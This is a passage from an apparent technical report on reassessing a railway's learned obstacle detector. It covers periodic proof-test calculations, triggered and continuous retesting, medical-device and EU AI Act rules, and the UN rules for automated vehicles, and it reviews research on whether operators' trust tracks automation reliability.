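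Stricter reassessment also has drawbacks. According to the interviews, assessors often have to recheck the whole system after retraining because they cannot tell which parts of its behaviour have changed. The available tools were expensive and found problems only after they had occurred. Organisations often chose not to retrain, mainly because they feared making the system worse. A rule that demands a full reassessment after every change could make them more reluctant, leaving an old detector in service while its surroundings change. The interviews are four years old, so the complaint about tools may be out of date. They also record experts' experience and do not measure how often assessments fail.

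Brecker and colleagues also want assessors to accommodate systems that learn continuously, and warn that excluding them would lose their benefits. That is hard to accept for the obstacle detector, because if it changed every night, the railway would never complete its 3,144 trials on a single version. The railway could carry old evidence over only by arguing that each new version was no worse than the last, and Zhao and colleagues' calculation for cars shows how much test driving even a modest doubt about that can add. The railway would do better to collect new pictures continuously but release a new detector only occasionally, after testing it.

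### How often and how thoroughly to test

Engineers have a well-developed theory of periodic tests for equipment that stands idle until an emergency. For example, the valve that applies a train's emergency brakes can seize without anyone noticing. In IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a "proof test" is a periodic test to detect hidden dangerous faults so that engineers can repair them.

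Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of λ per year, and a test every T years finds and repairs them all. At a time t after a test, the probability that the valve has a hidden fault is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This probability rises from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, so its average is

(1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

If λ is 0.02 per year, the average probability that the train's valve is out of order is 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.0025 with quarterly ones. If an emergency is equally likely at any time, testing four times as often therefore cuts the probability that the valve is out of order in an emergency to a quarter.

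Real tests miss some faults. A quick test may show that the valve moves but not that it applies full braking pressure. If the test reveals a share c of faults, the others remain until the railway replaces the valve after L years. The average probability of a hidden fault becomes

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

The table applies this to a valve with a ten-year life.

| Test programme | Average probability of a hidden fault |
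|---|---|
| Yearly, finds every fault | 0.010 |
| Quarterly, finds every fault | 0.0025 |
| Yearly, finds 80% of faults | 0.028 |
| Quarterly, finds 80% of faults | 0.022 |
| Yearly, finds 90% of faults | 0.019 |
| Yearly, finds 80% of faults, with a complete overhaul after five years | 0.018 |

At 80% coverage, the faults that the test cannot reveal add 0.02 to the average, however often the railway tests the valve. A yearly test that finds 90% of faults is better than a quarterly one that finds 80%, and a single overhaul halfway through the valve's life lowers the average more than three extra tests every year would. For equipment of this kind, IEC 61508 has one reliability band from 0.01 to 0.1 and a stricter one from 0.001 to 0.01. Assuming perfect coverage would put the quarterly-tested valve in the stricter band, but at 80% coverage it belongs in the less strict one.

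Once coverage is nearly complete, testing more often helps more than increasing coverage. At 99% coverage, moving from yearly to quarterly tests reduces the average from about 0.011 to 0.0035, whereas finding the last 1% of faults would reduce it only to 0.010.

For the detector, coverage means the share of relevant changes that the repeated tests could reveal. A monthly trial in heavy rain will show whether the detector has become worse in heavy rain, but not what happens when wet snow sticks to the lens. The equivalent of an overhaul is a new search for conditions that the test plan leaves out.

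### Where the detector differs from a valve

The calculation for the valve depends on physical wear, but a learned algorithm does not wear out. A frozen detector run again on the same stored pictures will normally get exactly the same score. Such a test could reveal a corrupted file or a faulty processor, but not drift. To detect drift, the railway needs to test with new pictures, or with new labels if its definition of an obstacle has changed.

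There is also no reliable value of λ for drift. Manufacturers can estimate how often a valve seizes from records of thousands of similar valves, but a camera update or a change in vegetation has no comparable failure rate. Changes in the surroundings also tend to be seasonal, whereas the formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate and independently of emergencies. Snow violates both assumptions because it falls in winter and brings down branches, so obstacles appear when the detector is least able to see them.

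Valves on different trains mostly fail one at a time, but if 40 trains run the same detector, a new kind of obstacle or a bad update affects all of them at once. However, a single test of the shared detector can also provide evidence about the whole fleet if the cameras are similar.

Repairing an algorithm also differs from repairing a machine. Replacing a seized valve restores it to a known condition, but retraining a detector to handle snow may make it worse in rain, so engineers have to repeat the rain tests as well as the snow tests.

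Finally, a mechanic can usually tell from one attempt whether a valve works, but the detector is expected to miss some obstacles, so the railway has to decide how many misses in a repeat test indicate a real change. Suppose the detector's miss rate in heavy rain has doubled from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25. If the railway runs 500 trials in those conditions and treats 16 or more misses as a sign of change, it would detect the doubling about 85% of the time. If the miss rate had not changed, it would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time.

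The railway could instead split the 500 yearly trials into five tests of 100, with an alarm at five misses. Each test would detect the doubling only 37% of the time, but because the tests would be more frequent, the railway would notice it after about five months on average instead of eight. However, it would also have a false alarm in nearly one year out of four instead of one in twenty. Adding up the results of successive small tests would help, as long as recent results count for more than old ones. If the railway pooled 100 new trials at the doubled rate with the original 500, giving every trial equal weight, the expected miss rate would rise only from 2% to about 2.3%.

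### Calendar, trigger or continuous watch

Airline pilots are a useful model for retesting AI algorithms because they face three kinds of reassessment. They typically return to a simulator about every six months, whether or not anyone doubts their skill, and practise emergencies that rarely occur on ordinary flights, such as an engine failure at take-off. They also need new training before they fly a different type of aircraft. Many airlines also analyse recorded data from ordinary flights.

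That is a good reason to repeat stress tests on a schedule even if the detector performs well in service. Ten encounters a year, nearly all in clear weather, provide very little evidence of how it performs in heavy rain. The comparison is less useful for setting the interval, because pilots forget procedures they do not practise, while a frozen detector does not change. Controllers who serve as the fallback also forget, so six-monthly exercises may suit them better than the algorithm. Alves and colleagues' report on aircraft with reduced crews includes a section on "Initial and Periodic Knowledge Checks" in its discussion of how to simulate people working with autonomous systems.

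Testing on a fixed schedule is simple and easy to audit, but a change can go undetected until the next test. If the change happens at a random time and the next test is certain to reveal it, yearly testing leaves it undetected for six months on average. The test date also matters, because a railway that always tested in June would have no results for snow.

When someone knows that a change has happened, the railway can reassess the system without waiting for the next scheduled test. It can also repeat only the work that the change has invalidated.

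| Change | What has gone out of date | What the railway should do |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain becomes more common | The overall miss rate | Reweight the existing results |
| The camera receives new software | The miss rate in every kind of weather | Film the same scenes with both versions, then repeat the trials if the results differ |
| The speed limit rises | The decision about which alarms came in time | Recalculate from the recorded alarm distances |
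| The definition of an obstacle changes | The right answers | Relabel the stored pictures and score the detector again |
| Engineers retrain the detector | All of the detector's results | Repeat the full set of tests |

The table works only if the people who make a change tell the people responsible for testing. In the breast-screening case, a change to the X-ray equipment caused the problem, so a rule that covered only changes to the AI model would not have triggered a new test. The railway's contract with its camera supplier should therefore require notice of every software update, however minor the supplier thinks it is.

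Continuous reassessment tries to close the remaining gap by checking the assumptions behind the test results throughout service. The run-time monitor does part of this by checking for inputs that the detector may handle badly. A continuous assurance case goes further by linking such evidence to the written argument that the system is safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes contracts between components that list the expected performance and the conditions under which it should hold. Engineers would keep these contracts under version control and revise them to reflect changes in the model, its training data, the operating conditions and the evidence from service.

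The detector's contract might limit its overall miss rate to 0.25%, provided that heavy rain accounts for no more than 7.9% of encounters, the camera runs a named version of its software and the train travels at no more than 100 km/h. If any condition fails, engineers know which claim to withdraw and which test to repeat, without waiting for a collision or a scheduled retest. However, the proposal is a research agenda without experimental results, and a contract can list only the conditions its writers thought of.

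The railway needs all three methods. Continuous monitoring can detect changes in the conditions it measures, triggers prompt a retest after known changes, and scheduled retests are a chance to find what the other two have missed.

### Medical devices

Medical regulators have gone furthest in planning for changes to a learned model. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. According to Rotalinti and colleagues, such a plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will validate them and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one. A railway regulator could similarly approve, for example, a yearly retraining of the detector together with the tests that each new version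 must pass.

The plan covers changes that the manufacturer makes, so other changes have to be found by monitoring the device in use. Rotalinti and colleagues say that manufacturers are mainly responsible for this monitoring, while regulators mostly enforce it through audits and surveillance duties. How often a manufacturer must monitor depends on the device and its setting. A model in a fast-changing clinic may need more updates than one trained on a large and stable body of data.

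In Britain, a developer must provide evidence that a medical device works as intended "under normal conditions of use" throughout its life. That wording supports reassessment but does not by itself require stress tests, which deliberately go beyond normal conditions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to maintain it throughout their life. It also requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to monitor performance after sale. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), quotes the duty to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" so that the provider can check that the system still complies. This non-binding guidance treats continuous and periodic monitoring as separate tasks. It recommends tracking a set of indicators and sending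 an automatic alert when one moves outside its usual range.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. Broadly, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider set out in advance are not substantial modifications, much as under an American change control plan. More rain on the line would not be one either, because it does not modify the system, so the provider would have to find that problem through monitoring.

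Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as recruitment. For AI in products covered by the first annex, the new date is 2 August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) names difficulties with technical standards as one reason for the delay. The article on monitoring after sale was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed. The Omnibus also replaced a planned compulsory monitoring template with a voluntary one, which the European Commission must publish with guidance by 2 September 2027.

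The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems put on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. New units of an existing model are also exempt while the design stays the same. This gives a provider a reason to leave an old model unchanged, which could reinforce the reluctance to retrain that Brecker and colleagues found. An unchanged model can therefore stay exempt indefinitely, even as its operating conditions become less like those in its original tests.

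The Act applies less directly to the train's detector. Only a few of its articles apply directly to the group of products that includes railways, road vehicles and aircraft. The European Union expects the laws for these sectors to eventually adopt requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, which cover accuracy and robustness but not monitoring after sale, the subject of Article 72. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group, but it requires new machinery rules to reflect Article 72 as well by 2 August 2028. Until railway law requires similar monitoring for AI, a European railway would have to rely on its existing safety duties for reassessing the detector.

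### Automated road vehicles

The UN rules for driverless vehicles are further advanced than the AI Act's railway provisions, though they are also not fully in force. The forum voted on two instruments in June 2026. The first is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The second is a global technical regulation, which countries must put into effect through their own laws.

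GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says the global version requires virtual, track and real-world tests before deployment, then monitoring and reporting over the vehicle's life. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that vehicles must have a system for storing data about automated driving. Investigators could use these records to find out what a car's software did before a crash. A manufacturer could also learn from them that its cars now drive in conditions its tests rarely included.

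The rules leave important details of reassessment open. A May 2026 working document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists system updates and their thresholds, and the practicalities of in-service monitoring, among the subjects for further work. If the threshold for requiring a new approval is too low, manufacturers may delay useful corrections to avoid the process. If it is too high, they may release a substantially different driving system based on the old one's tests.

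The main duties under the three regimes are to monitor systems in use and to reassess them after certain changes. None of the provisions described here sets a general interval for repeating stress tests. That is reasonable for laws that cover thousands of different products, but it leaves the choice of interval and coverage largely to the manufacturer or operator, who also pays for the tests.

### Which changes repetition catches

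Premise 4 is strongest for deliberate changes, such as a retrained detector or a new camera. The railway knows when these changes happen, can test them before they affect passengers, and can compare the new version with the old one on the same obstacles. It still needs enough trials, because a test with 100 encounters in heavy rain would fail to detect a doubled miss rate more often than not.

A good record of conditions is more useful than repeated trials for detecting changes in the surroundings. The record can show a shift towards heavy rain, which repeating identical track tests would not reveal. Trials need to be repeated when the detector's performance under a given condition may have changed, for instance because new vegetation along the line makes fallen branches harder to see.

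The premise is weakest for conditions that the tests do not cover. Trials in clear weather and rain will not reveal the misses that wet snow causes, however often the railway repeats them. Reports of near misses and incidents on other railways can suggest conditions to add. The railway should also spend part of each year's test budget on conditions it has never tried, even if that means repeating the rain trials less often.

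## Does trust follow the reliability people observe?

Even if a railway tests its detector soundly, builds a good fallback and repeats the tests on time, its controllers may expect the wrong things of the detector. Premise 5 is that people adjust their trust to the evidence. Controllers get some of that evidence from test reports and training, but they also see the detector at work every day, and this experience alone might be enough to teach them when to rely on it. Many researchers have tested this idea by changing how often a machine is right and checking whether people's trust changes too, and they have found that it does only sometimes.

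### A good match between trust and capability

Lee and See use "calibration" for how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. People overtrust a system if their trust exceeds its capability, and distrust it if their trust falls short. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust differs between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust.

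Suppose controller A expects the train's detector to succeed 99.8% of the time, whatever the weather. She is right on average, but misses are 20 times as common in heavy rain as in clear weather. Controller B knows how much worse the detector is in rain, but in all weather she expects ten times as many misses as actually occur.

| Misses per 1,000 encounters | Clear weather | Heavy rain | Overall |
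|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 1 | 20 | 1.95 |
| What controller A expects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What controller B expects | 10 | 200 | 19.5 |

Controller A's trust is well calibrated overall but has no resolution. In heavy rain she expects only a tenth of the misses that occur, so she has no reason to watch more closely then. Controller B's trust has good resolution but poor calibration. He would watch more closely in the rain, but he might also override the detector so often that the railway gained little from it.

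Lee and See also describe two kinds of specificity. With high functional specificity, trust differs between parts or modes of a system, so a controller might trust the train's brakes but doubt its camera. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as soon as capability does, even when the surroundings cause the change. A controller who knows that the detector is worse in heavy rain may still trust it too much during a downpour, because nothing in the control centre shows that it is raining on the line.

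### How researchers measure the match

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 publications and found three main ways of measuring calibration.

Researchers most often show people machines of different reliability and check whether the more reliable ones get higher trust ratings. This shows whether people rank the machines correctly, but not whether they trust each one the right amount. If controllers rated their trust in the detector at 90 out of 100 in clear weather and 80 in heavy rain, they would have the order right but could still trust it far too much in the rain. A rating of 80 also does not mean that a controller expects the detector to succeed 80% of the time.

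Other researchers vary a machine's reliability and calculate how strongly each person's trust ratings correlate with it. A strong correlation shows that trust changes with reliability, but the change may be too large or too small. Controller B's expectations, for example, would correlate perfectly with the detector's performance.

The remaining method compares people's behaviour with that of an ideal user. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could either check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could calculate the best number of images to delegate at each level of the aid's reliability. Delegating more than that counted as overtrust, and delegating fewer counted as undertrust. Only 18 of the 96 publications included a behavioural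 measure of this kind.

Total reliance can be misleading too. Suppose a controller sees 100 simulated encounters, and the detector is right in 80 and wrong in 20. She overrules it 13 times: 5 when it is right and 8 when it is wrong. A colleague also overrules it 13 times, but at random, so on average he corrects fewer than 3 of its 20 mistakes. Both rely on the detector in 87% of encounters, but she is better at telling right advice from wrong. Researchers therefore need to count reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

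Trust ratings and behaviour can also diverge because people rely on machines for reasons other than trust. A participant might delegate images to save effort. Lee and See list workload and self-confidence among the influences on reliance, so someone with modest trust in an aid may still follow it if she trusts her own judgement even less. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 study in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

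One response is to combine ratings and behaviour into a single trust score and compare it with a score for the machine. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that does this while people use it. After 144 logged steps in 15 sessions, they concluded that a system should judge calibration from the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two scores. One problem was that the machine's score started from a general benchmark, which might not reflect the specific task. The railway would make the same mistake if it compared controller A's trust with the detector's overall success rate, and it would find almost no gap even during a storm.

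### Three hundred decisions about coloured squares

Researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada used one simple task in several experiments on changing reliability. Participants saw a picture made of blue and orange squares, in a ratio of 51 to 49, and had to decide which colour was more common. An automated aid gave its own answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. After every ten trials, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the aid.

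Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, found that trust started high among people who began with a perfect aid and fell as the aid got worse. But trust also fell among people whose aid improved after starting out right half the time, which is no better than chance on a choice between two colours. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70% to 100%, and trust rose. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to rebuild after someone has used a very unreliable system, and that people should start using automation only when it is reliable enough.

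In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the task and measured behaviour directly. Participants gave their own answer, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. The researchers defined dependence as the share of disagreements in which a participant switched to the aid's answer. They recruited 139 people online and analysed 80, after excluding those whose own answers were so poor that they had probably not been paying attention.

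Rated trust did not change in either group. Dependence rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials as the aid improved, and fell by about 3 points per block as the aid got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

It is tempting to conclude that the participants' behaviour reflected a change that their ratings had missed. But someone with fixed habits could produce the same pattern. Suppose a participant's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches in 60% of the cases where she was wrong, because she tended to be unsure of those answers, and in 40% of the cases where she was right. A perfect aid disagrees with her only when she is wrong, so she switches 60% of the time. An aid that answers at random mostly contradicts her right answers, so she switches only

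0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%

of the time. Her dependence differs by 14 percentage points between the two aids, about as much as it changed in the experiment, even if she never notices that one is better than the other.

The participants in these experiments did not find out whether the aid had been right, which could explain why their trust did not follow its reliability. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, tested this by giving 80 new participants the correct answer after every trial. Trust still did not follow reliability, although they had expected it to. People who began with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout than people who began with the unreliable one, even after the first group's aid had become no better than chance and the second group's had stopped making mistakes.

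The evidence for this apparently strong effect of first impressions is weaker than the published significance level suggests. The analysis reports 452 degrees of freedom for a comparison between two groups totaling 80 people, so it appears to treat repeated ratings from one person as independent. The earlier experiment by Holland and colleagues, which gave no feedback, found no difference in trust between the groups.

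In all of these experiments, participants' final answers became more accurate as the aid improved and less accurate as it got worse. This is weak evidence that people were adjusting how much they relied on the aid, because someone who followed it blindly would show the same pattern most strongly.

People may also struggle to notice that reliability has changed. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) reports a virtual-reality study in which people's observations of such changes differed from what the underlying probabilities would predict. The railway needed hundreds of trials to detect a doubled miss rate, so a controller who relies on memory and general impressions is unlikely to notice a change of that size.

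If first impressions do matter, the railway should be careful about when it introduces the detector. Controllers who first worked with a poor prototype might go on distrusting much better versions. If the detector were introduced during a dry summer, controllers might keep trusting it too much when the autumn storms arrived.

### Failures that people notice

People's trust changes much more clearly when they see a machine fail. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway. The drivers could watch videos but remained responsible for safety. In one of their three drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. The drivers rated their trust aloud eight times per drive.

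After the first failure, trust fell by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Trust then recovered fully in the early group, whose drive continued long enough for the recovery to be observed. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but their attention to it later returned to roughly its earlier level.

Ebinger and colleagues see this as a sign of high temporal specificity, since trust fell when the car failed and rose when it worked again. But it isn't clear that trust should recover fully. A driver who has seen two dangerous swerves within a quarter of an hour has good reason to expect a third, unless she knows that someone has fixed the cause. A controller who sees the detector miss a branch in heavy rain should trust it less whenever it rains, not just for the next hour.

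In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) followed trust from one decision to the next. They drew on three patterns that Yang and colleagues had identified: trust at any moment stays close to its previous level, errors change it more than successes do, and these changes get smaller as people gain experience. Earlier tests of these patterns had mostly used simple tasks and people without relevant expertise.

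Kim and colleagues asked 50 licensed pharmacists to check whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. An AI system helped with 200 of each pharmacist's 300 decisions. After each of these, the pharmacists learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 100. All three regularities held. A correct AI prediction changed trust by an average of 3.0 points and an incorrect one by 15.8 points. Both changes shrank over time.

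The loss of trust also depended on whether the pharmacist had made the same error. When the AI challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a medicine, trust fell by about 18 points. When both had wrongly rejected the right medicine, it fell by only about 11, although that figure comes from fewer than 30 cases. People may therefore lose less trust after an error they share with the machine, even though a shared error is more dangerous if nobody else is checking.

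In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, trust showed a similar imbalance as people worked with a robot on a series of batteries. With a reliable robot, trust started fairly high and rose significantly between the first battery and the last. With an unreliable robot, it fell significantly over the whole series and also at most of the steps in between.

Trust can react strongly to errors and still have poor resolution. If controllers reacted to the detector as the pharmacists reacted to their AI, five or six successful detections would restore the trust lost after a miss. In heavy rain the detector succeeds 49 times for every miss, so trust would recover long before the next one. Trust would therefore be close to its maximum most of the time in both kinds of weather, and would barely reflect the difference between missing 1 obstacle in 50 and missing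 1 in 1,000.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their experiment that also affects this comparison. To make sure pharmacists saw enough errors, they chose pictures on which the AI was right only 79% of the time, compared with 98.5% normally. People who see errors less often may be more surprised by each one and lose more trust as a result.

### Studies in which ratings follow reliability

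In several other experiments, people did give higher ratings to more reliable machines. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports that 24 participants rated a model as more trustworthy when it was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time. In some blocks, the model was also better at one letter than at another. At 60% overall reliability, participants rated it as more trustworthy on its better letter, which shows some functional specificity. At 90%, their ratings for the two letters did not differ significantly, perhaps because the model made too few errors to reveal a pattern. If so, people using a detector that succeeds 99.8% of the time might also see too few errors to learn where it is less reliable.

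*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* compared several computer agents that worked with people in real time. Participants gave the most reliable agent the highest average rating and the unreliable ones much lower ratings. When two agents had equally high reliability, participants preferred the more predictable one. Trust can therefore change even when reliability does not. If an update made the train brake at less predictable moments, controllers might trust the detector less even if it missed no more obstacles than before.

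*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* also found a significant effect of system reliability on trust, but participants' average ratings varied widely, from 2.12 to 4.58. In the research that Lee and See review, trust changes substantially with a system's capability in some people and hardly at all in others. A group average that stays the same could therefore include people whose trust does follow capability.

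The people who trust automation most are not necessarily the worst at noticing its failures. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. A railway might therefore not get more attentive controllers by selecting the applicants who are most suspicious of automation.

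### Railway signallers and automatic route setting

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and used people who had never seen the machine before. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 British signallers who each had at least five years' experience with Automated Route Setting, a system that uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which should go first when some are late. Signallers monitor it and can step in at any time by setting a route themselves or switching off the automation for a section of track.

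The signallers all agreed that the system performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performed well during disruption. The railway wants its controllers to make this kind of distinction. A single question about trust would not have shown it, because the average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral.

Balfe and colleagues also observed the signallers at work, recording their activity every five seconds for 90 minutes. They compared signallers on the same workstation at the same time of day, when traffic should have been nearly identical. Those who intervened least reported more trust than those who intervened most, and were more likely to say they understood how the system worked and why it made its decisions. Trust had no detectable relationship with how much time signallers spent monitoring.

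The researchers suggest that understanding may matter more than reliability in real safety-critical systems, which are usually highly reliable. The evidence is tentative. They compared answers to 19 statements across three types of activity, making 57 comparisons among at most 19 signallers. About three comparisons would reach the usual level of significance by chance, and nine did. The link between trust and intervention is probably real, but the study is too small to show which beliefs are responsible.

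The evidence for good calibration is also incomplete. Balfe and colleagues did not measure how well the automation performed during disruption, so the signallers may have rated it too harshly or too generously. Only 3 of the 24 observation sessions included more than minor problems, so the study provides little evidence about what signallers do when trains are badly disrupted. Earlier research on the same system found that signallers rarely switched it off completely, and did so mostly during extreme disruption. That is consistent with the distinction they drew in their answers.

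### What separates the results

The most plausible explanation for much of the disagreement is how easily people could see the errors. A driver can feel a car swerve, and a signaller can see that a late train has gone ahead of the wrong one. Participants looking at nearly equal numbers of blue and orange squares could hardly tell whether the aid was right. But visible errors are not enough, because Holland and Neyedli's participants were given the correct answer 300 times and their trust still did not follow the aid's reliability.

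The way reliability changed may explain part of that result. Differences may be easier to notice when people compare two machines or two clearly separate sets of trials. In the colour task, reliability changed by only 10 percentage points at a time, and participants also had to keep making their own decisions. Holland and colleagues suggest that answering before seeing the advice might alter how people perceive it. If gradual change is harder to notice, controllers will be poor at detecting drift, even if they react strongly to a sudden fault.

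Higher stakes seem to make people more careful, but their effect is difficult to isolate. Ebinger and colleagues' drivers completed one drive in sunshine and another in heavy rain with poor visibility. Their average trust was 5.7 out of 7 in the sunshine and 3.8 in the rain. In the rain, they took over control 3.3 times per drive instead of 1.3, and spent 27% of their time looking at the video instead of 42%. The railway seems to need this kind of caution, but the car also swerved slightly several times in the rainy drive, and the drivers believed that half their payment depended on how well they drove. The experiment cannot show how much each of these contributed, or whether rain alone would have made drivers more cautious.

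Expertise probably helps because experts can judge more of a machine's decisions for themselves. A signaller knows what a sensible route looks like, so he can recognise a poor one. But experience can also raise trust in general. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. Wischnewski and colleagues found that only eight of the laboratory studies in their survey explicitly recruited experts and that none of the studies took place in the field, so the evidence from pharmacists and signallers is valuable but limited.

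None of these experiments varied visibility, stakes and expertise together, so it is uncertain how much each matters. They also measured trust at levels of reliability far below the detector's. On a scale from 0 to 100, success rates of 98% and 99.9% are less than two points apart, a small gap compared with the differences between individuals. A controller who rated the detector at 98 in heavy rain and 100 in clear weather might have excellent resolution, but a typical trust questionnaire would probably not show it. The railway would learn more by asking controllers how many of every 1,000 obstacles they expect the detector to miss, and by recording how closely they watch in each kind of weather.

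### What controllers could learn on the job

The part of premise 5 that concerns direct experience is credible for automation like route setting. The system makes decisions all day, experienced signallers can judge many of them, and its weaknesses appear in conditions they recognise. After five years, they have seen it succeed and fail often enough to know when to step in.

Controllers have far fewer chances to learn how reliable the detector is. The fleet encounters only ten obstacles a year. On average, it meets one in heavy rain every two years, and the detector would miss one in those conditions about once a century. Across all weather, the detector has a 56% chance of missing nothing during a controller's 30-year career. Even someone who learned perfectly from experience could not discover that it is 20 times worse in heavy rain.

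False alarms and unnecessary slowdowns are likely to shape controllers' trust, because controllers would see them much more often than missed obstacles. But a drop in false alarms can mean that the detector has also begun to miss real obstacles, so controllers might trust it more just as it became more dangerous.

Controllers can therefore learn from experience about frequent, visible faults, such as false alarms or a camera that keeps freezing. But they would have to learn the detector's miss rate in heavy rain from test results or from failures staged in training.

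## What test reports and rehearsed failures do to operators' trust

Most controllers will never see a stress test. Engineers run the tests on a track or in a simulator, and the results can reach the control centre through a report, label or certificate, or through training in which an instructor recreates the failures for controllers to handle. A report is cheap and can cover every condition in the test plan, while rehearsal takes hours of staff time and can cover only a few failures.

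### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how a model's stated accuracy on held-out data affects people's trust in it, both before and after they see how well it performs. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 people recruited online considered 40 real speed dates. For each date, they read about the pair, predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a machine learning model's prediction and could then change their own.

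Some participants received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large set of earlier cases. These statements were true, because the researchers had built four models with those scores. They then chose 40 dates on which all four models made the same predictions, so any difference between the groups came from the stated figure. After 20 dates, participants learned their own score and the model's observed accuracy, which was 80% in every group.

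Before this feedback, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate switched to its answer more often than the rest. A figure of 60% or 70% had about the same effect as no figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback but only 1.4% afterwards, and its effect on trust ratings declined similarly. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

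The second experiment, with 757 people, compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90% when the observed accuracy was either 55% or 100%. Among people who had observed 100%, those who had read 90% still switched more often than those who had read 60%. Among people who had observed 55%, the stated accuracy no longer made a significant difference.

In the third experiment, 1,042 people read that a model was 50% or 90% accurate and then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Observed accuracy affected their trust whichever figure they had read. The stated figure still mattered, even after a score of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%. Poor performance therefore weakens the effect of a good report but does not reliably remove it.

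The railway is most like the people who saw a perfect score. Its fleet meets only 20 obstacles in two years, and there is a 96% chance that the detector misses none of them. If the railway tested only in dry weather and reported a success rate of 99.9%, ordinary service would be unlikely to show operators that the figure was misleading. Test reports therefore probably affect trust more for systems that rarely fail than they did in most of these experiments.

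People can also read too much into a short record. A model that is right 90% of the time will score 80% or worse on about 13% of random sets of 20 cases, so someone who loses trust after such a score may be reacting to chance. Yin and colleagues recommend telling users how uncertain scores from such small samples are.

In the first experiment, every group followed the model more after the feedback, even people who had read that it was 95% accurate and then saw it score 80%. An exploratory analysis suggests that they were comparing the model's performance with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched its score. Yin and colleagues therefore suggest having people try a task unaided before they use a model.

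That comparison could mislead the railway's controllers. A controller who tried the task unaided might learn that the detector is better than she is, even in a storm, and stop looking for obstacles herself, although she could still catch many that it missed.

### Understanding the figure

People might not use an accuracy figure because they don't understand it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tested this with 281 people who decided whether to approve loans with help from an AI system. One group saw only the system's advice, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third group read both that figure and a comparison, such as the accuracy of a five-day weather forecast or the punctuality of French trains.

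The comparisons did not help people follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. A second study, in which each of 248 people saw comparisons from several fields, confirmed the result. He and colleagues conclude that understanding accuracy better does not necessarily improve reliance, and they suspect that people overrated their own skill. In a pilot study, 20 people working without advice judged only 43% of cases correctly, though the cases were split evenly between approval and rejection. However, the researchers had deliberately included difficult cases, and their model got four of the ten cases wrong.

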